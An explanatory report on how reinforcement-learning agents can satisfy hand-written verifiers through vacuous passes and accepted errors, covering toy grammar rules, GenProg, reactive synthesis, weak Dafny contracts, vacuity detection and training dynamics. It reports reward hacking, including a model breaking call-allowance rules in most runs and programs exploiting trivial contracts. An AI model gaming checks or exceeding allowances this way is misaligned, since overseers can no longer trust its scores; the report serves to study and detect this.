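# How a reinforcement-learning agent can satisfy a hand-written verifier while learning no intended rule

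## What is a hand-written verifier, and how can an agent pass one without learning its rule?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent produces an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward often comes from a hand-written verifier, a small program that the experimenter wrote to check a rule, such as that the answer equals 42, the code passes its tests, or the letter contains no commas. An agent can score close to 100% on a verifier and still have learned nothing of the rule behind it. Sometimes the verifier accepts wrong outputs. In other cases, the verifier works as designed and every output is fine, but the agent has stopped producing anything to which the rule applies.

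### Policies, rewards and verifiers

Training changes only the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outputs for each input. When a language model answers a question, its answer is one draw from that distribution, and a second attempt may differ. For training to teach a rule, outputs that follow the rule must therefore receive more reward than the outputs the agent would otherwise produce.

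For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the term. In earlier work, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct reply and zero for anything else. The training mix held roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which the verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one. The other half, 14,973 prompts, set constraints on the reply, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

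In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the trainer draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and an update to the model's parameters makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Most RLVR systems make that update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same question (64 in that paper's experiments) and raises or lowers the probability of each depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. Trainers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started from.

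Strip away the penalty and the choice of algorithm, and what remains is a very plain objective. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write it as

J = E[R(x, y)],

where x is a prompt, y is an output drawn from the policy, and R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is a probability, so J is just the chance that the verifier accepts a random output. Now take the accepted set, meaning all the outputs the verifier accepts. J depends on how often the policy lands inside that set. Where in the set it lands makes no difference, and two policies can both earn full reward without having a single output in common.

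### A toy language with one rule

Suppose an agent writes short sentences in a toy language with a few dozen nouns and verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) uses a similar artificial language, with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, to study how neural networks learn agreement. The experimenter wants the agent to learn the intended rule, that a plural noun takes a plural verb. The checker finds the noun, looks up whether it is plural, and if it is, inspects the verb. "The dogs bark" passes and "the dogs barks" fails. "The dog barks" also passes, because the rule applies only to plural nouns. Assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes and that the agent already writes singular sentences correctly.

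If the agent writes only sentences with singular subjects, they all pass and it scores 100%, yet it may have learned nothing about plurals. It might choose the verb form at random when given a plural subject, but its score up to that point would be the same as if it knew the rule.

The loophole exists because the rule "If the noun is plural, the verb must be plural" is a conditional. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when its first half is false, so an agent that never uses a plural noun satisfies the rule whatever verbs it uses.

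The trigger of a rule, or its antecedent, is the condition under which the rule requires something. In this example, the trigger is the presence of a plural noun. A vacuous pass is an accepted output in which the trigger never occurs, such as "the dog barks". An applied pass is an accepted output in which the trigger occurs and the output follows the rule, such as "the dogs bark". The singular sentences form a degenerate sublanguage, a small subset of the possible outputs in which every output is accepted and the trigger never occurs. A degenerate sublanguage can be far smaller than the set of all singular sentences, since an agent that writes "the dog barks" a thousand times also scores 100%.

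The same problem arises outside grammar. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example in FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which an agent has to walk to a goal without stepping into a hole. The specification also requires that if the agent ever passes a square labeled "act", it must later pass one labeled "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and then "reset", which triggers the requirement and meets it, while the other avoids "act", so the requirement never applies. Both routes satisfy the specification with probability 1 and earn the same task reward, so an experimenter with only those two numbers could not tell which route the agent took.

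### When the rule does not apply

The all-singular agent gets a perfect score in the toy language because the verifier is designed to accept when the trigger is absent. Real graders often do the same. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) presents Sauron, an AI system that grades other AI agents' work against lists of written criteria. Under Sauron's instructions, a criterion such as "negatives shown in parentheses" counts as satisfied if the document contains no negative numbers.

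People grade this way as well. One criterion in the Sauron tests required an agent to recheck its February data after the user asked whether the total was complete. The user never asked. Sauron failed the agent for not rechecking, whereas the human annotators passed it, because nothing had triggered the requirement. (All of this was grading of recorded runs. Sanayei and colleagues leave the use of Sauron as a training reward to future work.)

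Other designers keep untriggered rules out of the count. The verifier in *Anchor* (2026), which checks what agents leave behind in business software, returns PASS, FAIL or NA for each rule. Its constraint score excludes the NAs, so it is the share of applicable rules that passed. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) also uses three verdicts: yes, no and not applicable. The question "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" gets "not applicable" when the response applies no regulation. But a criterion that does apply gets the same verdict if the record doesn't contain enough information to answer it, so the number of "not applicable" verdicts can overstate how many rules went untriggered.

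Leaving these cases out works well enough in an evaluation, but in training every output needs a reward, and a share of the applicable cases is undefined when there are none. The obvious solution is to accept the output. For a single sentence, this is hard to fault, because "the dog barks" is grammatical and a grammar checker should accept it.

### The score as a formula

If the verifier accepts every output in which the trigger is absent, and makes no mistakes on the rest, two quantities fix the score. The trigger rate, a, is the share of the agent's outputs in which the trigger occurs. Conditional compliance, c, is the share that follow the rule among those outputs. Untriggered outputs make up 1 − a of the total, and all of them pass. Triggered outputs make up the remaining a, and a fraction c of them pass. Adding the two gives

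score = (1 − a) + ac = 1 − a(1 − c).

The term a(1 − c) is the share of all outputs that break the rule. It shrinks as c approaches 1, which is what the experimenter wants, but it also shrinks as a approaches 0.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 sentences, of which 20 contain a plural noun, and the verb agrees in 5 of those 20. Then a is 0.02 and c, the conditional compliance, is 0.25. The checker rejects 15 sentences and accepts 985, for a score of 98.5%. Of the accepted sentences, 980 are vacuous passes and 5 are applied passes. Choosing the verb by coin toss would have got about 10 of the 20 right, so the agent did worse than chance on agreement, the only thing the experimenter cared about.

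Very different agents can arrive at that same 98.5%.

| Sentences with a plural noun, per 1,000 | Of these, correct | Conditional compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 985 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 500 | 485 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 98.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 98.5% |
| 0 | none to judge | undefined | 100% |

Solving the formula for c gives c = 1 − (1 − score)/a. Since a is at most 1, the score is an upper bound on c, the conditional compliance. It gives no lower bound, so an agent that scores 98.5% may follow the rule nearly every time it applies, or never. The agent in the bottom row has the best score in the table, but its behavior provides no evidence of whether it follows the rule.

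### Vacuous passes and accepted errors

The verifier discussed so far makes no mistakes, but most real ones do, and those mistakes give an agent another way to score highly. Moya, Thornley and Lin use the term "accepted errors" for responses that satisfy the verifier but fail the intended task. For example, a program may pass every test but fail on inputs that the tests omit. A model asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples may instead list each example's label, which passes because the verifier checks only the labels. As such responses become more common, reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

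The toy language's checker can also accept errors. Suppose it identifies plural nouns by a final "s". It would then treat "children" as singular and accept "the children runs", even though the plural noun triggers the rule and the agent has broken it.

Misses of this sort are possible wherever a program stands in for a sentence of ordinary language. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses a rule-based gate to check the tool calls of AI agents. Each rule pairs a sentence from a written security policy with a predicate that the program evaluates to enforce it. According to the paper, three of the predicates depart from their sentences. Such a departure can make a verifier too strict as easily as too lax, but only the lax ones produce accepted errors. The gate also allows vacuous passes, even where its predicates match the policy. Its rules govern calls to particular tools, so an agent that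 never calls those tools can never break a rule.

A small addition to the formula covers both failures. Let m be the share of rule-breaking outputs that the checker misses. The checker now rejects only a(1 − c)(1 − m) of all outputs, so

score = 1 − a(1 − c)(1 − m).

The score reaches 100% if the agent always follows the rule (c = 1), never triggers it (a = 0), or breaks it only where the checker misses the violation (m = 1). The reward is the same in all three cases, but only in the first has the agent shown any ability to follow the rule. Tampering with the checker, for instance by overwriting its code so that it accepts everything, is a different failure that this report does not cover.

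An accepted error is a wrong output that the verifier passes, such as "the children runs", and anyone who knows the language can spot the mistake. Reading the output won't reveal a vacuous pass, because a sentence like "the dog barks" is correct.

Moya and colleagues assume a verifier that never rejects a correct response, and they divide the accepted responses to each prompt into correct responses and "hacks", their shorter word for accepted errors. They measure the hacked share, the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks. That suits the problem they study, but the agent that writes only singular sentences has a hacked share of zero, because every sentence is correct. An expert who marked randomly chosen accepted sentences right or wrong would find nothing to correct, however many she checked. She would have to look at the thousand sentences together to notice that none of them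 has a plural in it.

Whether that absence is a fault depends on the experimenter's purpose, so the same output, with the same score from the same verifier, can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. If a rule says that an agent must ask for confirmation before it transfers money, an agent that never transfers money complies fully, and the bank may be satisfied with that. The experimenter in the toy example isn't satisfied, because the exercise was meant to teach agreement.

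## In what ways can a rule hold without ever being applied?

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. It therefore always holds if P is never true, or if Q is so weak that it is always true. The all-singular agent passes its grammar check in the first way. Programmers, mathematicians and hardware engineers often encounter both cases, usually by accident. More than twenty years ago, hardware engineers developed a way to detect many of them.

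### A trigger that never occurs

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which component may use a shared resource, such as a memory bus. Its designer wants it to grant every request eventually. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, that requirement is

G(request → F grant).

The formula G(request → F grant) means that every request is eventually granted, where G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". It is a standard illustration of vacuous truth because it holds on any run in which no request arrives. Even an arbiter with its grant wire disconnected satisfies it on such a run.

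The FrozenLake specification contains a clause of the same shape. Bacchiani writes the whole of it as

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first two clauses take some work to satisfy, while the last costs nothing on the route that avoids "act". A specification can therefore be demanding as a whole while one of its clauses sits idle.

### A rule about the members of an empty list

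Rules about "all items" are conditionals. For example, a list is in ascending order if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ whenever i and i + 1 are both positions in the list. An empty list and a list with one number have no such pair of positions, so both are in order.

GenProg repairs programs by evolving variants of the faulty code, and the more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests scored as sorted because it contained no numbers out of order.

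An empty list is also a wrong answer to a request to sort some numbers, so it is both a vacuous pass and an accepted error. Being wrong made it easier to catch, since anyone who compared the output with the input would have noticed the missing numbers. A test that required the output to contain those numbers would have rejected the empty list.

In another project, the experimenters capped the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program performs no computation, so these programs never reached the cap. Anecdotes like these show that an automated search can find such loopholes, but not how often it does.

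### Hypotheses that cannot all be true

A mathematical theorem usually has the form

(H₁ ∧ H₂ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ) → C,

with hypotheses on the left and a conclusion on the right. If the hypotheses contradict one another, nothing can satisfy them all, and the theorem holds whatever C is. Human mathematicians rarely publish such theorems. Language models that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements produce them quite easily, and the usual safeguard, the proof assistant Lean, doesn't help. Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows. It doesn't check that anything could satisfy the hypotheses.

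Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, met the problem while building a training set from 869,659 mathematics problems. One of the statements their model wrote has two hypotheses, first that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and second that tan θ = 2√3. The conclusion is that θ = 5π/3. The tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, so the second hypothesis contradicts the conclusion. Lean would still accept a proof, because setting z = 1 in the first hypothesis gives 1 = −1, and anything follows from a contradiction.

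Their filter, which they call hypothesis rejection, replaces the conclusion of each statement with False and has the prover attempt a proof. If the attempt succeeds, the hypotheses must contradict one another, and the statement is discarded. For the example above, the proof is one line that applies the first hypothesis to the number 1. After this filter and a second one, in which the model graded statements for quality, 712,073 statements remained. A failed attempt doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, because the prover may have missed a contradiction.

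Two years later, contradictory hypotheses still turned up in benchmarks used to compare provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting overlapping versions separately. The checks produced 398 findings with a machine-checkable certificate. These findings include false theorems and improper axioms as well as vacuous theorems, so 398 is only an upper limit on the number of theorems the checks proved vacuous.

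One example comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal statement of one problem specified that N was the smallest period of a sequence by saying that no number smaller than N is a period. But Lean can prove almost immediately that a smaller period exists, because shifting a sequence by zero places, for example, always leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses could never hold, so Lean accepted a trivial proof.

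Other contradictions are much harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, based on entry 7.13.5 of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. A translation of the statement back into ordinary language had passed as faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that the statement's hypothesis about the completeness of the list of zeros contradicted its hypothesis about their order.

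The project now tests whether a finished proof depends on its goal. Its checker replaces the goal with an opaque placeholder and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the goal, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. Hypothesis rejection requires a prover to search for such a contradiction, but if the finished proof already uses one, this test requires no separate search.

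Vacuous truth matters more when a new theorem rests on assumptions that nobody has formally proved. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a result in geometry whose Lean version at first assumed several theorems from the literature. If any of these were false as formalized, the main theorems would hold vacuously. So the mathematicians had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they believed reachable, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumed theorems. If the assumptions were inconsistent, the stronger result would be provable, as would any other statement. The mathematicians also began replacing the assumed theorems with formal proofs, one at a time. Even a formal proof shows only that a theorem is true as written in Lean, so somebody still has to compare the Lean statement with the published one.

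### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The hypotheses of a theorem are fixed before anyone starts the proof, but a machine that acts in the world may be able to make the hypotheses of its rules false.

This happens in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a controller automatically from a specification of the form

assumption → guarantee.

The assumption describes how the environment will behave, and the guarantee describes what the controller must achieve if the environment behaves that way. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example of a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls leave the middle column as the only passage between the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever while sharing the maze with a moving obstacle. If the obstacle stayed in the passage, the task would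 be impossible, so the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners. In the intended solution, the robot and the obstacle take turns using the passage.

Majumdar and colleagues gave this specification to slugs, a synthesis tool. In the strategy it produced, the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, drives to the lower left corner, and stays there. The obstacle can no longer return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to meet its guarantee. It never visits either of its own corners again. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot parks in the passage instead, with the same effect. Both responses satisfy the specification. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this.

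Majumdar and colleagues require the robot to always leave some possible continuation in which the obstacle keeps reaching its corners. Requiring both the assumption and the guarantee to come true would be too strict, because the robot can't force the obstacle to reach its corners. With the weaker condition added, their algorithm finds the turn-taking strategy, and its worst-case running time grows with the square of the problem size, as it does for the standard method.

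A single run can't show whether the robot meets the condition. If the obstacle never returns to the lower left corner, the robot may be blocking the way, or the way may be open and the obstacle didn't take it. To tell which, one has to know what else could have happened under the robot's strategy.

### Specifications that exclude almost nothing

In all of these cases, the problem is in the condition, P, of "if P, then Q". Recent work on machine-written software provides many examples where the problem is in the consequence, Q.

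In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a contract next to the code. A "requires" line states what the code may assume about its input, an "ensures" line states what must be true of the result, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. The proof covers inputs that no test would have reached, but it establishes only what the contract states, and any program that terminates without an error meets "ensures true".

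In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the Dafny verifier's verdicts. The training set had 618 programming exercises with formal contracts. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and a separate check gave zero to any program that altered its contract. On 265 held-out exercises, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

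Tan then looked at the programs the model was writing. One exercise, called Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least zero, so the verifier correctly accepted the model's program, which returned zero. In another exercise, the task was to compute the area of farmland left after some deductions. Its contract was strict enough, but it included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called that function.

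It is unclear how much of the 0.581 came from contracts like these, because Tan examined only the five exercises for which the training run had logged outputs. In a second experiment, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, on how faithfully each contract expressed its task, and on how much of the solution it gave away. About half passed, and on these the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the drop from 0.581 must come from removing hollow contracts. But the filter also removed easy tasks, the new collection drew on other sources, and the required output format changed, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate that effect.

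Contracts can be weak to any degree. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether language models can write specifications for programming problems. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote that the two numbers must not both be even. That excludes many wrong answers but allows 3 and 6. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of formalized algebra problems, catalogs the extreme case, statements with no content. Some have the conclusion True. In others, the theorem looks sensible but a definition earlier in the file makes its central concept equivalent to True, so a reader who checks only the theorem will miss the problem.

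When machines write specifications in bulk, some that constrain nothing get into training and test sets. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a collection of translated Dafny programs had preconditions and postconditions that were true by definition. Its curators had a language model judge each task five times, followed the majority verdict, and kept 67 tasks.

When the model also writes the contract, it can make the contract trivial through either the precondition or the postcondition. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to "ensures true", which demands nothing of the result, and to "requires false", which permits no input, so any code satisfies it. The stated reason is that an empty contract always verifies and a serious attempt often doesn't, so a model might learn to prefer the empty one.

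### Vacuity detection in hardware

Hardware engineers encountered all this in model checking, where a program examines every possible run of a circuit model and reports whether a formula holds on all of them. When the formula fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that the engineer can study. When the formula holds, model checkers traditionally returned only "true".

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, who worked on model checking at IBM, estimated that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, 2010). They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the circuit's surroundings.

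The 20% is a rule of thumb from one company's practice with designs that nobody had debugged yet. Whether "always" holds also depends on the setting. An engineer who writes a rule about requests expects the circuit to receive some, so if none arrive, something has gone wrong. The bank's rule about money transfers, however, can go unapplied without anything being wrong.

Beer and colleagues gave an efficient test for a restricted class of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi then extended it to a much wider class, using a definition that doesn't mention triggers. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, adopts their definition that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it doesn't affect whether it holds. A part has no effect if no replacement formula would change the verdict.

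### How the test works

Nobody can try every possible replacement, but for most formulas one is enough. To test whether "grant" has any effect in G(request → F grant), one can replace it with the constant false, as though no grant ever came. Extra grants can only help satisfy the formula, so false makes it hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds, it will hold under any other replacement. The direction reverses for a part to the left of the arrow. Extra requests can only create more obligations, so the hardest replacement for "request" is the constant true.

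With false in place of "grant", the formula demands that every request lead to something impossible. The only way to comply is to have no requests, so the new formula amounts to

G ¬request.

The engineer runs the model checker again on this version. If it holds, the model never produces a request and the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that contains a request. Since the original formula holds on every run, a grant must have followed, and this is evidence that the original rule was applied. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an interesting witness. An engineer can read through it to see whether the circuit handles a request in the intended way.

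Replacing "request" with true gives

G F grant,

which demands that grants keep coming forever. An arbiter that issues grants on a timer and ignores its request line satisfies this. Requests may well arrive, and a grant follows each one, but the original formula still holds vacuously because the requests make no difference. A check that only looked for the trigger would have missed it.

| Run | Original formula | "grant" replaced with false | "request" replaced with true |
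|---|---|---|---|
| No requests and no grants | holds | holds | fails |
| One request, a later grant, then nothing | holds | fails | fails |
| One request, with grants at every step | holds | fails | holds |

Only the run in the middle row shows both parts of the rule at work.

Each part of the formula needs one extra check, so the total computation is at most roughly that of an ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. The shortcut fails when the same part occurs on both sides of an implication arrow. For example, "Once the request line goes up, it stays up" means that a request now implies a request at the next step. Replacing "request" with either true or false throughout makes the rule hold trivially, even though the original rule forbids the line from dropping once it is up. Arie Gurfinkel and Marsha Chechik extended vacuity detection to such formulas in 2004.

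The same substitution detects many of the failures outside hardware. In hypothesis rejection, the replaced part is a theorem's conclusion. In the sorting test, replacing "xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁" with false leaves a rule that only lists with fewer than two numbers can satisfy, and GenProg's repaired program still satisfies it. In FrozenLake, making "reset" impossible turns the last clause into G ¬act. Bacchiani works out by hand that the route avoiding the square still meets the specification, while the route crossing it no longer does.

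Cowbell Packing has a weak contract, which requires far less than the exercise does, and no rearrangement of that contract can reveal what its author left out. If one replaces the postcondition "result >= 0" with false, no program can meet the contract for a valid input, so the test counts the postcondition as having had an effect. The test would flag the precondition, because a result of zero satisfies the postcondition even when the input is invalid. But an engineer would learn little from that flag, since many correct programs also work on inputs that their contracts exclude.

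Vacuity in the model checker's sense is also all or nothing. If an agent writes 999 singular sentences and one correct plural one, the plural sentence is an interesting witness, so the grammar rule no longer holds vacuously. For a learned policy, it is more useful to measure how often the rule applies, which Bacchiani does as a share of successful runs.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now include vacuity detection as a standard step. It finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. A model checker has a formula whose parts it can replace and a model that covers every possible run, whereas a hand-written verifier is usually a script or a set of tests that receives only the outputs the agent produces.

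## Why does training settle on outputs where the rule does nothing?

A loophole in a verifier matters only if training leads the agent to use it. In the toy language, an agent can reach a perfect score by learning that plural nouns take plural verbs, or by no longer using plural nouns. Which of these happens depends on what the agent wrote before training, how often it followed the rule by chance, and how training on one sentence changes the probability of others.

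### A tie in the reward

"The dog barks" and "the dogs bark" both earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor the rule. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the same tie arises with any verifier that returns only 0 or 1 and accepts more than one output. Infinitely many policies then share the top score.

This differs from the more familiar problem in which breaking a rule earns more reward than keeping it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies that problem using tasks that can be completed within the rules, but where the best rule-breaking run earns strictly more than the best compliant one. In one task, the agent has an allowance of calls to an outside service and can finish more work by exceeding it. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks contained such a conflict. After 128 updates, 97.9%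 of the model's runs on those tasks broke the rules and earned more than any compliant strategy could. The higher reward is enough to explain that result. In the toy language, however, the best vacuous policy and the best rule-following policy earn the same reward, so something else must explain why training settles on the vacuous one.

Part of the reason is that all accepted outputs earn the same reward, but attempts that require the rule are more likely to be rejected. An agent that gets plural agreement right a quarter of the time earns 0.25 on average for attempting a plural sentence and 1 for a singular one. Until it has learned the rule, it earns more by avoiding sentences that need it.

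### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty breaks the tie. With the penalty, the objective for a single prompt is

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the policy that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the agent's outputs. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

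R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(1/β), leaves the rejected ones alone, and rescales. If one accepted output was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely afterward.

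Suppose the agent starts with 30% vacuous passes, 2% applied passes and 68% rejected outputs. The checker never rejects a singular sentence, so every rejected output contains a plural noun, and conditional compliance starts at 2/70, or 2.9%. The formula gives these optima.

| β | Vacuous | Applied | Rejected | Conditional compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 2% | 68% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
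| 0.5 | 72.8% | 4.9% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 81.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

As β shrinks, the share of vacuous outputs approaches 30/32, or about 94%. Dymetman proves that the limiting policy is always the starting policy with the rejected outputs removed, and that no other policy that always passes the verifier is closer to the starting policy.

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy favors vacuous passes, where the rule does nothing, over passes that apply it. The starting policy writes vacuous passes 30% of the time and applied passes 2% of the time. If outputs of each kind keep their original proportions, a policy that writes only vacuous passes (all singular) has a KL divergence of −ln 0.30, or 1.2, from the starting policy, and one that writes only applied passes has a divergence of −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Both earn full reward, so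 the all-singular policy scores higher on the penalized objective.

At β = 0.1, the agent seldom writes a plural noun, but the last column of the table shows that when it does, the verb almost always agrees. This agent has learned the rule but rarely has to apply it. The KL optimum therefore explains a low trigger rate, but not how an agent can score close to 100% while getting most of its plurals wrong. That can happen only if training lacks the KL penalty or misses the optimum.

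*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimal distribution tends to concentrate its probability on a few outputs. In the example, this happens because the optimum inherits the starting model's uneven probabilities. If the starting model spreads its probability broadly, that spread can also survive training. On one task in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a measure of answer variety was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with a fairly strong penalty. On another task, however, the same penalty left the model correct far less often than a rival method did.

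### Training without the penalty

Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the KL penalty as needlessly conservative. Without the penalty, the objective has no single best policy, so the result depends on the path training takes. For a very simple policy, one can calculate that path exactly.

Give every possible output i its own adjustable number zᵢ and its own weight wᵢ = exp(zᵢ). The policy chooses output i with probability πᵢ = wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the weights. This is a softmax, the same function that language models use to choose the next token, except that here it chooses whole outputs from a table. Now let training follow the exact gradient of J, the chance of acceptance, in infinitely small steps. The derivative of J with respect to zᵢ is πᵢ(Rᵢ − J), so for an accepted output

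dzᵢ/dt = πᵢ(1 − J).

Since wᵢ = exp(zᵢ), the weight changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ πᵢ(1 − J) = wᵢ²(1 − J)/W,

and its reciprocal at the rate

d(1/wᵢ)/dt = −(1 − J)/W.

The right-hand side is the same for every accepted output. The reciprocals of all the accepted weights therefore fall in step, and for any two accepted outputs i and j,

1/wᵢ − 1/wⱼ stays constant throughout training.

(This holds for the weights, not for the probabilities, which also depend on W.)

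Suppose the agent starts with one vacuous string at probability 0.10 and a hundred applied strings at 0.001 each, and the verifier rejects everything else. Scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so we can set the starting weights equal to the probabilities. The reciprocal of the vacuous weight is then 10, and that of each applied weight is 1,000. As the first falls from 10 toward 0, the others fall from 1,000 toward 990. The vacuous weight therefore grows without limit, while each applied weight can grow by only about 1%, from 0.001 to 0.00101.

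Training does push the vacuous string's weight that far. The derivatives with respect to the zᵢ add up to zero, so the sum of the zᵢ never changes. As the share of rejected outputs shrinks to nothing, some accepted weight has to grow without limit, and only the vacuous string's weight can. By the time it has grown tenfold, it is about ten times the combined weight of all hundred applied strings, and the vacuous string's share of outputs eventually approaches 100%.

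Outputs that use the rule and outputs where it does nothing each made up 10% of the total at the start. A KL penalty, however weak, would have kept the two groups equal at the optimum, with about half the outputs using the rule. Under plain gradient ascent, no outputs use the rule by the end of training.

In this table, training settles on the string because it starts as the single likeliest accepted output, not because it is vacuous. If the sentence at 0.10 had been "the dogs bark", the agent would have ended up writing only that. The likeliest output can also belong to a group with a much lower total probability. Suppose that the 2% of applied passes in the earlier example were a single sentence, while the 30% of vacuous passes were 300 sentences at 0.1% each. The agent would end up writing only the applied sentence. The danger is therefore greatest when the starting agent already favors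 a phrase that happens to avoid the trigger.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this feedback for a softmax over outcomes. For two accepted outputs with probabilities πᵢ and πⱼ, the log of their probability ratio changes at the rate (1 − J)(πᵢ − πⱼ), where J is the expected reward. The more probable output therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu also used GRPO to train an agent on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded areas. The agent put most of its probability on one area, despite a bonus for randomness. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had come up in the group, the agent covered all four.

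The factor 1 − J shrinks the updates as the score nears 100%, and a real training run stops long before the agent outputs only one string. The table also treats "the dogs bark" and "the cats bark" as unrelated, which no neural network does.

### When outputs share parameters

A neural network computes the probability of every output from the same parameters, so an update that favors one sentence also moves others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this with a coupling between two outputs i and j,

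Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ,

where Uᵢ is the gradient of the log probability of output i. To a first approximation, a small update that rewards j raises the log probability of i if Kᵢⱼ is positive and lowers it if Kᵢⱼ is negative. Among correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found much stronger positive coupling between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different ones, where the coupling was weak or negative.

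Coupling could keep the hundred applied strings from losing out to the vacuous string. If the network treats them as a block, each success with one raises the probability of the other ninety-nine. Moya and colleagues analyze a softmax with one adjustable number for each group of responses. In that model, whether the probability ratio between two accepted groups rises or falls depends only on which group is more probable. A block of applied strings that starts with the same total probability as the vacuous string therefore stays equal to it.

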